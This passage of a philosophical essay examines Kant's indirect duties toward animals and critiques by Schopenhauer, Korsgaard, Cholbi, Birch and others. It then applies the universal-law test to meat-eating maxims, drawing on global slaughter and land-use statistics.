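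A Kantian could say instead that torturing a dog *expresses* a bad character, whatever it does to the torturer's feelings. That would cover the man without empathy. But the Kantian would then have to explain why enjoying a dog's pain shows a bad character. The obvious explanation is that the dog's pain matters, and Kant's argument was supposed to work without assuming that.

### Schopenhauer and the old dog

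Schopenhauer thought Kant's position outraged genuine morality. He said that, for Kant, we are to have sympathy for animals "only for practice", so that we get better at sympathising with people.

Baranzke answers that Kant thought all other duties depend on duties to oneself, since I can be bound to other people only by a law that comes from my own reason. She concludes that he took cruelty to animals very seriously. He probably did, but Schopenhauer objected to Kant's reason for condemning cruelty, not to how strongly he condemned it. Cholbi states the objection more precisely. Kant holds that ignoring an animal's welfare is wrong because it misuses our moral agency, whereas Cholbi thinks it misuses our agency because it wrongs the animal.

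Timmermann's account of indirect duties makes Kant's position look worse. If I owe you money and can repay it only by cheque, I must write you a cheque, but there is nothing morally good about writing cheques as such. For Kant, treating an animal decently is likewise a mere means, good only because it helps me look after my own moral health.

*Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004) raises a further objection to the example of the old dog. Kant thinks it is a mistake to see animals as people, yet he asks us to take advantage of this mistake, when it would be more consistent to tell the dog's master to stop making it. Korsgaard doubts that the master can sincerely love the dog, or be grateful to it, if he believes that it has no claim on him. Birch replies that Kant could settle for something that feels like love and gratitude but involves no judgement that the dog matters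 for its own sake, though Birch thinks this only shows how ugly Kant's view is.

These objections are stronger against gratitude than against Kant's ban on cruelty. A person who winces when a dog is beaten has made no mistake, because the dog is in pain. But if the dog's service only resembles merit, the master who rewards it is responding to merit the dog doesn't have.

### Using animals and maltreating them

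Broadie and Pybus also try to show that Kant's argument leads to absurdity. They take him to be saying that if we use animals as means, we will end up using rational beings as mere means. But animals, they argue, are things in Kant's sense, and he can't draw a morally relevant distinction between them and other things, since only rationality could be morally relevant and animals lack it. His argument would therefore apply to everything we use, and we would have a duty not to use hammers.

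The American philosopher Tom Regan, who later became a leading defender of animal rights, replied in 1976. According to Broadie and Pybus's summary two years later, Regan argued that Kant never says we should avoid using animals as means, only that we should not maltreat them. Using an animal is not the same as maltreating it, since a blind man uses his guide dog but may treat it with love and devotion.

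Regan is right about this. Kant explicitly allows people to put animals to work. He can also explain why his argument doesn't extend to hammers, because hitting nails doesn't dull anyone's sympathy. This explanation requires only that causing suffering affects the person who does it, not that suffering gives animals moral status.

Broadie and Pybus's better point is that Kant claimed to be stating clearly what ordinary people already believe about morality, but most people think that the capacity to suffer is itself a reason to treat animals well. Kant appeals to ordinary moral judgement when it supports him, so he cannot easily dismiss it here.

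### If only reason counts

In *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, Sebo (2005) argues that Kant's reason for excluding animals would also exclude most of what we care about in human beings. If rational nature alone is an end in itself, our bodies and our pains matter only so far as they affect our reason. I must not cut off your head, because you need your brain to think. But you can reason well with one arm, so I seem to have no direct duty not to cut off the other. Since an anaesthetic suspends reason, Sebo says, surgeons would have a direct duty not to anaesthetise their patients, but only an indirect duty not to amputate their limbs against their will.

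A Kantian has a good answer to the example of the arm. Respecting people's reason includes respecting the ends they set with it. Someone who cuts off your arm against your will disregards your ends, however well you can reason afterwards. The patient who asks for an anaesthetic has made freedom from pain one of her ends, so the surgeon respects her reason by anaesthetising her.

Sebo would reply that we are then protecting an end that comes from inclination, the wish not to be hurt, and that animals have the same wish. Reason only checks whether the end is acceptable. The Kantian must say that the wish counts because a rational being has adopted it as an end, and that in an animal it is only an inclination. This is consistent, but hard to believe about severe pain. When someone has burnt his hand, our reason for helping him is not that he has adopted the end of not being in pain. Philosophers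 who want a Kantian duty owed to animals themselves often start from this point.

### Human beings who lack reason

Birch notes that Kant's distinction between persons and things is not "speciesist", since a rational being from another planet would be a person. But some human beings cannot reason in the way Kant requires. A newborn baby cannot set ends by reasoning or be bound by a duty, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to.

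Timmermann suggests that we treat infants well for the sake of the rationality they are beginning to have. He thinks that people who can never become autonomous, or never become so again, should probably have the same moral status as animals. He also argues that animal pain has direct moral weight, so on his own account such people would still have some protection. On Kant's account, giving them that status would mean that we owe them nothing. Cruelty to them would still be wrong, but killing them quickly and painlessly would not wrong them.

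Baranzke avoids this result by saying we must assume that every human being is a moral subject, including those who never act as one. She admits that we cannot prove this from experience. The assumption is natural for someone who is asleep, and perhaps for a baby. It is harder to justify for a person who has never been able to reason and never will be, unless being human is enough. Diamond thinks it is, but Kant cannot agree, because he bases the worth of human beings on their reason.

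Comparing these people with animals makes the problem worse. Sebo mentions studies in which chimpanzees and bonobos communicated with symbols and solved simple problems about as well as a human child. A Kantian can answer that these abilities are not autonomy in Kant's sense, which is the capacity to act on a moral law. That is a reasonable answer about chimpanzees, but some human beings lack this capacity too.

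Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, compares animals to passive citizens in Kant's political philosophy. Kant distinguishes active citizens, who take part in making the laws, from passive citizens, among whom he counts children, servants and all women (6:314–315). Camenzind criticises him for excluding women and servants, who are as able to take part as anyone. But Kant does not conclude that active citizens may treat passive ones as mere means, since the law protects both. Similarly, animals cannot belong to a community whose members bind one another by moral laws, but it does not follow that they exist for the members' use.

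Women and servants are rational beings, so they have rights whether or not they vote, but this objection doesn't cover infants. If we may not use an infant as a mere means, then taking part in mutual obligation is not necessary for protection, and Kant needs a further argument to show that animals are only means. Camenzind cannot find one. Kant argues at 4:428 that neither our inclinations nor their objects have absolute worth, and he places animals below persons in the same passage. But even if only persons have *absolute* worth, animals might still have a worth that doesn't depend on their usefulness to persons. The sheep's pelt isn't evidence against this, because it evolved to keep the sheep warm.

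### The modern defence

Several recent Kantians think Kant's position is adequate as it stands. Camenzind discusses four of them: Lara Denis, Matthew Altman, Patrick Kain and Federica Basaglia. They mostly argue from what Kant's rules require in practice. These rules go beyond what many people in his time would have accepted, and some go beyond what the law requires now. For example, Kant calls for gratitude to a horse, which no animal welfare law requires. Denis adds that Kant's duties extend even to insects. Altman compares Kant's view with those of the utilitarian Peter Singer and of Regan on killing for food, hunting, experiments and other cases, and concludes that it doesn't contradict theirs.

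Basaglia also gives reasons for preferring Kant's theory to its rivals. A utilitarian adds up interests, so the pleasure of a large enough crowd might outweigh the pain of one bull in a bullring. On Kant's theory, no crowd, however large, can release me from a duty to myself. This is a real advantage. Basaglia thinks Schopenhauer's ethics of compassion is unstable because people differ so much in how compassionate they are. This is a weaker reason to prefer Kant, because Kant's own argument against cruelty relies on a feeling that some people lack.

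Camenzind replies that Kant and his rivals agree much less than these writers suggest. Regan's theory forbids even painless slaughter and would end animal farming, whereas Kant allows people to kill animals. The difference over experiments is less obvious. Kant requires that an experiment serve an important purpose and cause no more pain than necessary. A utilitarian requires both too, but then asks whether the benefit is large enough to justify the pain. If a medicine could be modestly improved only by making a hundred monkeys suffer severely, Kant's conditions would seem to allow the experiment, while a utilitarian might well forbid it.

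Altman says that human interests do not automatically trump those of animals. Camenzind thinks this is misleading, because Kant never weighs animal interests at all. When Kant tells us to spare an animal, he appeals to a human duty. Likewise, he admired how Leibniz treated a worm, but did not think Leibniz owed it anything.

Kant's defenders are right that he condemns most of the cruelty his critics accuse him of ignoring. But they have shown only that his rules are humane, and the critics object mainly to his reason for them.

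### Slaughter and meat

Kant himself held that we may kill animals for food. He says at 6:443 that human beings are authorised to kill them quickly and without pain, and he does not add that we must need the meat. Someone who has plenty of bread and eats mutton because he likes it therefore does nothing wrong, as long as the sheep died quickly. A butcher who lets a sheep die slowly to save himself trouble acts wrongly, although he doesn't wrong the sheep.

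Amirehtesham argues in *Kant on Vegetarianism* that Kant's philosophy as a whole favours vegetarianism, because his principles are universal while his remarks about killing animals only reflect the time in which he lived. This is hard to accept, because Kant's permission to kill animals follows naturally from his claim that they are things and that we have no duties to them. We would have to change that claim to reach a different conclusion.

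It is less clear why killing animals does not damage our sympathy if cruelty to them does. Kropka (2021), in *Kantian Approaches to Animals and Obligations*, notes that Kant judges our treatment of animals by how it resembles our treatment of people. Overworking a horse, for example, is like overworking a labourer. But the closest human parallels to slaughtering a healthy animal are murder and euthanasia, and Kant permits neither. His best answer is that the feeling he wants to protect is a shared feeling of suffering, so if the animal dies without pain, the butcher has no suffering to ignore.

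This answer fits the *Metaphysics of Morals* but not everything in Kant's lectures, where he mentions that English butchers may not sit on juries because their work has inured them to death. If he believed this, he thought that killing could harden a person even when it was part of an ordinary trade. People who buy their meat would then avoid this risk to their own sympathy by paying a butcher to take it. Kant does not discuss whether they may do so. He does not discuss modern farming either, although Cholbi notes that Denis and Dan Egonsson think his principles condemn it.

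Kant's remarks about gratitude may also restrict slaughter more than he noticed. If a dog's long service resembles merit, so does the service of a cow who has given a family milk for ten years. A farmer who sends her to the butcher when she stops giving milk treats her much as the master in the lectures treats his old dog.

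## Can universal law protect animals directly?

Kant argues that we owe nothing to animals because only a being with a will like ours can put us under a duty. But laws can protect people who have no part in making them. A country's law against murder, for example, protects tourists who can't vote there. So even if only rational beings can make moral laws, they might still be bound to make laws that cover animals.

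### Making a law and being protected by one

In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2004) imagines a country where only men can vote. The men pass a law guaranteeing everyone free speech, and one of them then tries to silence a woman. She can't stop him by making a law, but she has a claim on him under a law whose authority he accepts. Korsgaard thinks Kant confused these two ways of obliging someone. He was right that animals take no part in moral lawmaking, but it doesn't follow that they have no claims on us.

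Kant ties duties to the will of the person to whom we owe them. Korsgaard (2012), in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, explains why with a promise to meet for lunch. By promising, I give you my right to decide whether I go, and only you can release me. We have in effect made a small law together. Kant thinks that all rational beings similarly will the law against using people as mere means, which is why they can hold one another to it. An animal cannot hold me to a duty or release me from one.

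Korsgaard calls this a reciprocity argument and compares it with one of David Hume's. Hume thought that if we lived among rational creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment, we should treat them gently but would owe them no justice. She objects that a small group with a weapon that could destroy cities would then owe the rest of us no justice. Kant avoids this result because he bases rights on everyone's freedom, not on a balance of power.

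But Kant also holds that all moral obligation comes from the agent's own will. Your will can oblige me only because I have already made it my law to respect your choices. If my will also commits me to treating animals as ends, they can oblige me too, through their natures rather than their wills.

Korsgaard's reply to Kant is good, but it shows only that a moral law *could* cover animals. A parliament that can protect foreigners may decide not to. Korsgaard still needs to show that rational beings must will a law that protects animals.

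### What the universal law test allows

The obvious way to show that universal law protects animals directly would be to find a contradiction in the maxims of people who harm them, but Korsgaard admits that the test is unlikely to produce one. Most of the things people do to animals, such as eating them for pleasure or hunting them for sport, are natural actions, which work however many people do them. Fishing a species to extinction might be an exception, but the test would then show only a duty to other people who want to fish.

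Korsgaard also considers a researcher who lures a former pet cat onto the laboratory table by promising it a treat. The trick is much like a false promise, but cats, unlike lenders, would keep coming however many researchers tricked them, so the researcher's maxim passes the test. Because the test would equally fail to protect gullible human beings, she concludes that it is inadequate, not that the trick is acceptable.

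A contradiction in the will is no easier to find. A law of hurting animals whenever this is useful does not threaten my general ability to pursue my ends, as long as I am never the one hurt under it.

### The argument from our own good

Korsgaard therefore returns to Kant's argument for the Formula of Humanity and tries to show that it proves more than he thought. In Korsgaard's 2012 version, it runs roughly as follows:

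1. A rational being pursues an end only if she takes it to be good. This means taking it that everyone has some reason to promote the end, though other reasons may outweigh it.
2. Most of our ends are simply things we want. They are good *for us*, but it doesn't follow that they are good absolutely, so that other people have a reason to care about them.
3. We nevertheless pursue them as if they were good absolutely, and expect others not to get in our way without an important reason. In doing so, we treat ourselves as ends in ourselves. It is as though each of us said, "What matters to me matters, because I matter."
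4. When I first choose such an end, my only ground for treating it as good absolutely is that it is good for me. I am therefore claiming this standing as a being for whom things can be good or bad, not as a lawmaker.
5. Other animals are also beings for whom things can be good or bad.
6. I am therefore committed to treating them as ends in themselves.

She departs from Kant at step 4. If I decide to grow vegetables, I have to weed the garden whether or not I feel like it, and when I do, I am respecting a law I made for myself. But respect for that law can't have been my reason for choosing to have a garden, because I had not yet made the law.

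Korsgaard distinguishes two senses of "end in itself". A being is an end in itself in the active sense if its choices make laws for others, and in the passive sense if we must treat its good as good absolutely. Kant thought the two senses were equivalent. Korsgaard argues that people are ends in themselves in both senses, and animals only in the passive sense. She adds that food, sex, comfort and freedom from pain and fear are good for us because we are animate beings, not because we reason.

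Sebo (2019) describes the argument as an extension of her earlier work. She had argued that anyone who values anything must value all rational beings as ends, and she now argues the same for all sentient beings, meaning those that can feel.

This is an argument for a wider Formula of Humanity. It uses universal law only in the thin sense that if I claim something on a certain ground, I must grant it to everyone to whom the same ground applies. Hare required this of any moral judgement, but Kant's test is a different requirement, and a cruel maxim can still pass it.

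### Does my pain matter only because I am rational?

One could accept that I must value other beings on the same ground as I value myself, but disagree about what that ground is. Perhaps I value my comfort and freedom from pain only as those of a *rational* being. I would then be willing a law that protects your animal nature, because you are rational too, but not a pig's.

Korsgaard replies that nothing in the argument supports this restriction. Only rational beings have to make assumptions about their own value, but it doesn't follow that these assumptions are only about rational beings. In her 2004 lecture, she says that anyone who claimed to value himself in this restricted way would be lying or deceiving himself. She compares him to a white man who says that in valuing his freedom he values only the freedom of white men. If a genetic test showed that he wasn't white, he would have to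 agree that his own freedom didn't matter.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested to her that she could put the point as Hare would. Suppose you are about to lose your rationality, but can first decide whether someone will torture you afterwards. Could you honestly say that it won't matter? Your answer helps show what your objection to torture is based on. If you would still object, being rational was not an essential part of your reason for objecting.

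An opponent may still say that the pain won't matter, perhaps because he thinks he will no longer exist once he has lost his reason. But even if the victim won't be him, we still need to know whether the victim's pain matters.

He could also compare his body, after his reason has gone, to a corpse. Many people want others to treat their bodies respectfully after death, without thinking that corpses are ends in themselves. They care about a corpse because of whose it was, and he might care about his body in the same way. This explains some of our concern for people with severe dementia, but not why we would give them painkillers, which we don't give to corpses.

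Another evasion is to say that my interests matter simply because they are mine. Korsgaard answers that this would rule out duties to other people as well as to animals, since "mine" refers to only one person. It also gives nobody else a reason to care about my interests.

Birch raises a more serious objection. He grants for the sake of argument that we can value ourselves as sentient beings and often do, but points out that the argument works only if we *must*. A Kantian can say that food, comfort and freedom from pain and fear are good for us as rational beings, because they keep us able to reason. Sex for pleasure is harder to explain this way, but nobody has to regard it as good. According to Birch, Kant himself saw no good in it. If the only goods we have to value are those that sustain our reason, the argument establishes no duties to animals.

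This misdescribes our attitude to pain. A dying woman who asks for morphine wants the pain to stop because of what it is like, not to protect her ability to reason, which the drug may cloud. A dog's pain may be bad for the dog in the same way. But Birch is right that a rational being could, like a very strict Stoic, refuse to treat her own pain as a reason for anybody to do anything. Korsgaard cannot show that such a being contradicts herself. Korsgaard's argument applies to those who think their own pain gives others a reason to help, which is nearly everyone, but Kant wanted a law that holds for *every* rational being.

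Birch also doubts step 1. He says he might eat a piece of cake while thinking it bad to do so, without being any less rational. On his reconstruction, Korsgaard needs the even stronger claim that we must regard our ends as good before we choose them.

Her earlier defence of Kant raises a further difficulty, because it traced the value of our ends to our power of rational choice. If that power is the source of all value, it seems natural to conclude that animal interests have value only in creatures that can choose rationally. She can answer that a being may need reason to confer value, but not to receive it. This answer is consistent, and it relies again on the distinction between lawmakers and those they protect. But it makes animals' standing depend on our valuing them, so it is hard to see what would make a dog's agony bad absolutely in a world without rational beings.

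### Who owns the earth?

Even if we have moral duties to animals, they seem to have no legal rights under Kant's theory of justice. A right entitles its holder, or the state, to use force, and Kant thinks force is justified only to protect freedom. Animals do not choose their own way of life, so they apparently have no freedom for the law to protect.

Korsgaard uses Kant's account of property to argue that animals have a claim to the earth if we do. Kant assumes that human beings originally possess the earth in common, because each of us has a right to be wherever nature or chance has put us (6:262). We had no choice about being here and have to use the earth's resources to live, but the same is true of animals. She argues that if this is the basis of common possession, the earth belongs to them as well. If we give up the assumption instead, nobody gave the world to human beings either, and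 our control over animals is simply power.

Kant considered it wrong for one person to be completely at another's mercy, even if the stronger one never abuses his position. Korsgaard says individual animals are in this situation, since human beings act against them as an organised body. She therefore thinks kindness is not enough, and that we can be rightly related to animals only if the law protects them.

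She is persuasive about ownership, because Kant simply assumes that people can own animals. But the freedom she attributes to animals, roughly that of using their own bodies to make a decent life, is much more limited than the freedom Kant had in mind. She also leaves open which rights animals should have, though she mentions duties to preserve habitats, a right of domestic animals not to starve, and the thought that animals' bodies are not ours to use as we please.

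### Insects, plants and predators

If everything for which something can be good is an end in itself, the argument may also protect weeds and cars, since rain is good for weeds and hard braking is bad for a car. Korsgaard says that what is bad for a car is actually bad for the people who use it. A plant has a good of its own, because it functions so as to survive and reproduce, but it has no point of view from which things go well or badly. An animal does have one, and Korsgaard uses "good for" to mean good from such a point of view.

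The line therefore falls at sentience, and Birch warns that this does not match how biologists use the word "animal". Jellyfish and sponges may well feel nothing, while scientists still disagree about insects, molluscs and fish. Korsgaard's principle could protect a bee, but whether it does depends on whether bees are sentient.

She was less sure about plants in the past. In a note to the 2004 lecture, she admits, "at the risk of being thought a complete lunatic", that she is tempted to extend some concern to them, and perhaps even to machines. She suggests that moral standing might come in degrees or kinds. Such concern is less strange than it sounds, since many people wince when someone smashes a fine tool. But it doesn't follow from step 4, because I don't pursue my own good merely as something that functions.

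Predators are a problem for any theory that gives animals moral claims. A lion does nothing wrong when it kills a gazelle. Korsgaard explains that animals are not aware of the principles they act on, so they can't ask whether they should act on them. But the gazelle is an end in itself, so we might wonder whether we ought to save it.

In *Précis of fellow creatures*, a summary of her 2018 book on animals, Korsgaard (2022) says that utilitarian defenders of animals think we should end predation if we knew how. Without predators, somebody would have to control prey numbers, and all wild animals would in effect become domestic. Abolitionists, who oppose any use of animals for human purposes, want no domestic animals at all. Concern for animals thus seems to lead to two opposite policies.

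She calls the first policy "creation ethics" and compares it to gentrification, because it moves one community out to make room for another that suits us better. If we redesigned tigers to live without prey, we would be replacing them with other animals rather than benefiting them. This is a reasonable objection to redesigning nature, but it doesn't settle whether we should rescue a particular gazelle, which would certainly benefit.

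Korsgaard accepts that we may be unable to treat every animal as an end in itself, since life preys on life, but she denies that this refutes the duty. On her Kantian view, our obligations come from laws we ourselves endorse, and circumstances may prevent us from living up to them. Whether anyone may blame us for falling short is a separate question. Her view gives us little guidance when we can protect some animals only by harming others. But as she says, some cases are easy, because we do not need to hunt, and a citizen of a rich country does not need to eat animals.

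### Killing without pain

Korsgaard thinks that even the quick and painless death Kant allowed can be a serious loss to the animal. She follows Aristotle in holding that a creature's good is to function well. Since functioning well is essentially the same as living, she concludes that life itself is the good. Pleasure matters both as part of this good and because it guides a healthy animal to what is good for it.

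Korsgaard also holds that goodness is "tethered", meaning that whatever is good must be good *for* someone. There is no neutral point of view from which we could add up the goods of different creatures. On her view, if a farmer kills a hen and raises another that lives equally well, the second hen's life can't make up for what the first has lost. A utilitarian might say that nothing has been lost.

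She concludes that we should not eat animals, even if they are farmed humanely. She also rejects scientific experiments on them. She accepts keeping working animals and pets only if their lives with us are compatible with their good and institutions ensure that they are not wholly at the mercy of individual people.

Birch finds a tension in Korsgaard's position. She allows owners to neuter their pets, even though the animals may have a natural inclination to raise young, because owners can provide good substitutes for what the pets lose. Birch asks why a farmer who treats an animal well in every other respect could not similarly shorten its life.

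I think she has an answer, though Birch says the book leaves the tension unresolved. A neutered cat lives on to enjoy the warmth and company that make up for what it has lost, but nothing can make up for an early death, because the animal is no longer there. Killing the animal isn't good for it, even if, as the farmer could say, its life was good on the whole.

Tethered goodness causes more trouble when interests conflict. If rats are eating a village's grain, most of us think the villagers matter more. Korsgaard says that such rankings make no sense, because the villagers matter more only to themselves and to others who care about them. In 2004 she was less strict, and suggested that a deeper sense of self might explain why it seems worse to mistreat "higher" animals. Without such a ranking, she needs another way to show that the villagers may kill the rats.

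### Cholbi's direct duty

Cholbi instead thinks Kant's mistake lay in his classification of goods, not in his account of what we assume when we act. For Kant, the only unconditioned good is a good rational will. Everything else is good only if it stands in the right relation to such a will. Courage is bad in a robber, for example, and even happiness is good only if it accompanies a good will. Because animals do not have rational wills, Kant had to class their welfare as a conditioned good.

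According to Cholbi, animal welfare belongs in neither class. Asking how it relates to a good will makes no more sense than asking whether Paris is north or south of the Sea of Tranquillity, which is on the moon. Cholbi holds that animal welfare is good in itself. This is plausible if we think of a cat asleep in the sun. A murderer's happiness may offend us because he doesn't deserve it, but a cat can't earn or forfeit its comfort.

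We therefore have a direct duty to promote animal welfare, which Cholbi considers imperfect. The latitude this allows shouldn't worry us too much. Someone who has really made animal welfare one of his ends may decide which animals to help, but he will not torture one for fun.

More controversially, Cholbi allows broadly consequentialist reasoning about animals, though not about people. We may not kill one person to save five, but on his view a farmer could presumably kill one infected cow to save a herd, and the villagers could weigh the harm to the rats against their own need for grain. This fits what most people believe and makes conflicts easier to resolve than on Korsgaard's theory. It also makes painless killing easier to defend, because if total animal welfare is what counts, a second happy hen may well make up for the loss of the first.

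Korsgaard would ask how Cholbi knows that animal welfare is good in this way. She avoids claims about intrinsic value because, as she reads Kant, we have no insight into it and can establish values only as assumptions that rational action requires. Cholbi amends Kant's theory of value to include animal welfare instead of deriving its value from the theory. I find his starting point easier to accept than hers because the badness of a dog's pain is more obvious than any theory about what I assume when I plant vegetables. But someone who starts there no longer relies much on Kant, or on universal law at all.

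### Choosing laws without knowing your species

A third approach keeps the idea of laws that everyone could accept but limits what the lawmakers know about themselves. Rawls's veil of ignorance hides from people whether they will be rich or talented, because nobody deserves to be born with these advantages. Rawls did not extend this protection to animals. The philosopher Mark Rowlands argued in the 1990s that he should have, since nobody deserves to be born human or rational either. If the veil hides these facts too, the people choosing the laws must consider that they might be born as animals such as pigs.

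A common objection is that a pig could not take part in the choice. This repeats Kant's mistake, because the people behind the veil need reason only while choosing the principles, not when they live under them. Another objection is that I could not have been a pig. That may be true, but the veil is meant to stop people from favouring themselves, and it can do this even if the situation it describes is impossible.

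The species-blind veil protects animals directly, which Kant's test fails to do. Under Kant's test, a man who enjoys hunting can will that everyone hunt, because he knows that nobody will hunt him. Behind the veil, he doesn't know this, so he has a strong reason to reject the law. The veil also excludes plants without a separate argument, because someone who turned out to be a plant would have no experiences to worry about.

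But this protection comes from self-interest under ignorance, which is close to what Schopenhauer accused Kant of relying on. The hunter behind the veil rejects hunting because he might turn out to be the prey, not because he finds a contradiction in it. Rowlands can reply that ignorance turns self-interest into impartiality, but he still has to justify hiding people's species from them. He argues that nobody deserves their species or their ability to reason. A Kantian who thinks reason gives people their special standing will not agree that having it is mere luck.

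What the veil of ignorance implies about farming also depends on whether the choice of principles affects who will exist. If the people behind the veil know that they will exist whatever they choose, they have good reason to forbid slaughter, since any of them might be the animal killed. If their choice does affect who will exist, some of them might prefer a short, pleasant life on a farm to no life at all.

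## Does eating meat fail the test?

Whether buying meat fails Kant's test may depend on the shopper's reason for buying it. The test is less demanding than a veil of ignorance that hides people's species, which would require shoppers to consider that they might be the pig. The table gives the full wording of four maxims about meat.

| Maxim | Circumstances (C) | Act (A) | Purpose (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
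| Pleasure | I can get meat and have plenty of other food | Eat meat | Enjoy it |
| Economy | I am shopping for meat | Buy the cheapest, whatever the treatment of the animal | Save money |
| Survival | I have no other food | Hunt an animal and eat it | Stay alive |
| Abstinence | I have plenty of other food, and farms make animals suffer | Give up meat | Reduce that suffering |

### Eating meat for pleasure

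If the pleasure maxim were a universal law, everyone who enjoyed meat and could get it would eat it. That world would look much like ours. Farms produced 374 million tonnes of meat in 2024, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's (FAO) *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025). Using FAO data, Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) puts the number of land animals slaughtered that year at 87.9 billion, most of them chickens. Our World in Data's *Land animals slaughtered for meat, World, 1961 to 2023* notes that such counts omit deaths during production and chickens slaughtered in the egg industry, so the true total is higher.

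Fish are harder to count because official statistics record them by weight. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) gives an estimated total of about 124 billion farmed fish killed for food in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) puts the average wild catch at 1.1 to 2.2 trillion fish a year between 2000 and 2019, though some of these became animal feed or bait.

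A lamb chop tastes just as good when everyone eats meat, so the law doesn't defeat the maxim's purpose. A false promise, by contrast, brings in no money when everyone makes false promises. Nor does the law make the act inconceivable, because eating is a natural action. At step 4 the eater has nothing to fear from the law, since nobody will eat him. The textbook chapter *Eating Animals* agrees that, on Kant's own view, we can both conceive and will meat-eating as a universal law, and that only indirect duties therefore restrict it.

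Cholbi (2017) argued that Kantian consistency concerns rational agency, so preferences alone don't bring a creature within its scope. This was a reply to a member of the public who suggested that it is inconsistent to respect one's own preferences while ignoring a pig's preference not to die.

The pleasure maxim therefore fails only if we add a further premise. One candidate is that animals are ends in themselves, as Korsgaard argues. If they are, enjoying the taste of lamb does not justify killing a lamb. But someone who accepts that premise no longer needs to ask what would happen if everyone ate meat. The premise could instead be about resources, and the maxim could then fail even if animals were only things.

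### If everyone ate like an American

*What's your beef?*, Shahvisi's essay for a general audience, compares countries to supermarket customers in the first Covid lockdown. Indians, Iranians and Thais are restrained shoppers, because everyone could eat as they do on less grazing land than the world uses now. Russians and Spaniards stockpile. Americans, Australians and the French are hoarders, because there isn't enough land for everyone to eat as they do. Shahvisi concludes that Kant would call someone immoral for eating 124 kg of meat a year, the American average.

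Calculations support the claim of a land shortage. In *Human appropriation of land for food*, Alexander, Brown and colleagues (2016) calculated how much farmland it would take to feed everyone the average diet of each country in 2011, including food that consumers wasted, at world average yields. They expressed the result as a share of all land, including ice and desert. Our World in Data's *How much of the world's land would we need* converts this to a share of habitable land, which it takes to be 71% of the total.

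| If everyone ate the average diet of | Share of all land needed | Share of habitable land needed |
|---|---|---|
| India | 15.8% | 22% |
| China | 28.6% | 40% |
| The world in 2011 | 35.1% | 49% |
| The United States | 97.7% | 138% |
| New Zealand | 135.8% | 191% |

Feeding everyone the American diet would take about 12.7 billion hectares, but the world has only about 9.2 billion habitable hectares. It would therefore have been physically impossible in 2011 for everyone to eat like an American, so a universal law that everyone does so looks like an unusually clear contradiction in conception.

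But the impossibility depends on crop yields. Alexander and colleagues say that their index is not a forecast, because farming would adapt if diets changed. They also found that Americans used about 1 hectare each to feed themselves, while the same diet would take 1.8 hectares at average yields. At 1 hectare each, the seven billion people alive in 2011 would have needed roughly three-quarters of the habitable land. Other countries could not simply copy American yields, because soils and climates differ. Still, if eating a large steak is wrong only because land is short, a few decades of good plant breeding could make it permissible. Kant's duty to help also depends on facts, but these are lasting facts about human beings.

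The contradiction also depends on how much meat people intend to eat, which the pleasure maxim doesn't specify. Most people who eat meat because they like it aren't trying to eat the American quantity of 124 kg a year, and only a maxim of eating that much fails. If everyone acted on the pleasure maxim and land ran short, meat would cost more, and people would eat less of it and enjoy what they had.

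Eating less meat, or meat from a different animal, removes the problem. Beef and mutton take up most of the land. According to Our World in Data, everyone could adopt the diets of some countries without using more farmland than at present, and nearly all of those countries eat well under 10 kg of beef per person a year. Americans would have to cut their beef and mutton by more than two-thirds to reach that level. In 2011 the Chinese ate about half the world average of beef but more than twice the average of pork, and everyone could have eaten as they did on less farmland than was already in use. The resource premise therefore counts against eating a lot of beef but hardly at all against eating pork. It even supports replacing beef with chicken, which would mean killing many more animals for the same weight of meat.

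This makes the failure look like a false negative. There isn't enough coast for everyone to own a cottage by the sea, but few people think it is wrong to own one. The tennis player who likes empty courts avoided a similar failure by adding a sensible condition to his maxim, and the meat-eater can likewise resolve to eat no more meat than everyone could have.

However, a heavy eater can add a condition, just as the fare dodger did. He can eat 124 kg a year *as long as most people eat much less*. Shahvisi's real complaint, that such a person claims more than a fair share, is reasonable, but it requires a view about what people's fair shares are. Salomon (2025), in *What If Everyone Did That?*, argues that this question suits free-riding and that moral theorists were wrong to extend it to everything else. The heavy eater isn't clearly a free rider, because many people who eat little beef can't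 afford more, whereas passengers who buy tickets keep a system going.

The resource premise does better at step 4. If everyone tried to eat like an American, farmers would use more land and grain for cattle, and bread would become more expensive. Anyone might one day be poor, and people need food to pursue any end. So even a rational agent who is rich now has a reason not to will the law, much as the prosperous man cannot will a world in which no one helps others. At most, this argument supports an imperfect duty to be moderate.

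### Buying the cheapest meat

If everyone bought the cheapest meat, farms that spent money on their animals' comfort would lose their customers, and the others would compete on price. Shoppers would still save money, perhaps more than before, so the economy maxim involves no contradiction in conception.

There may be a contradiction in the will, because cheap farming endangers people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism* mentions the pathogens that spread among crowded animals with weak immune systems, and the routine use of antibiotics. Everyone may need antibiotics that work, so a shopper has some reason not to will a law that would make them less effective. This argument relies on a premise about human health, so it would no longer apply if farms gave up the drugs but kept the cages.

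The phrase "whatever the treatment of the animal" seems the worst thing about the maxim, but that argument doesn't use it. Kant's indirect duty comes closer to addressing it, but the shopper never sees the farm and may be kind to his own dog. For Kant, the verdict would depend on whether ignoring distant suffering dulls sympathy in the way that causing suffering does. If animals are ends in themselves, we can object, without appealing to psychology, that the shopper values their pain at less than the few pence he saves. The encyclopedia also mentions the risk of injury and death to slaughterhouse workers. Everyone agrees that these workers are persons, so someone who bought the cheapest meat whatever happened to them would violate the Formula of Humanity.

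### Hunting to stay alive

The survival maxim applies only to people who have no other food. When there are few of them, they can all hunt and there will be enough game. But in a famine a whole city might hunt, and the deer would soon be gone. On the practical reading, the maxim would then defeat itself, which would be an absurd reason to forbid a starving man to hunt. A condition such as taking no more than he needs would help in most cases, though not in the worst famines.

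The hunter has a strong case at step 4, because a law against the hunter's act would be much harder to will than a law allowing it. The same is true of eating the dead to survive.

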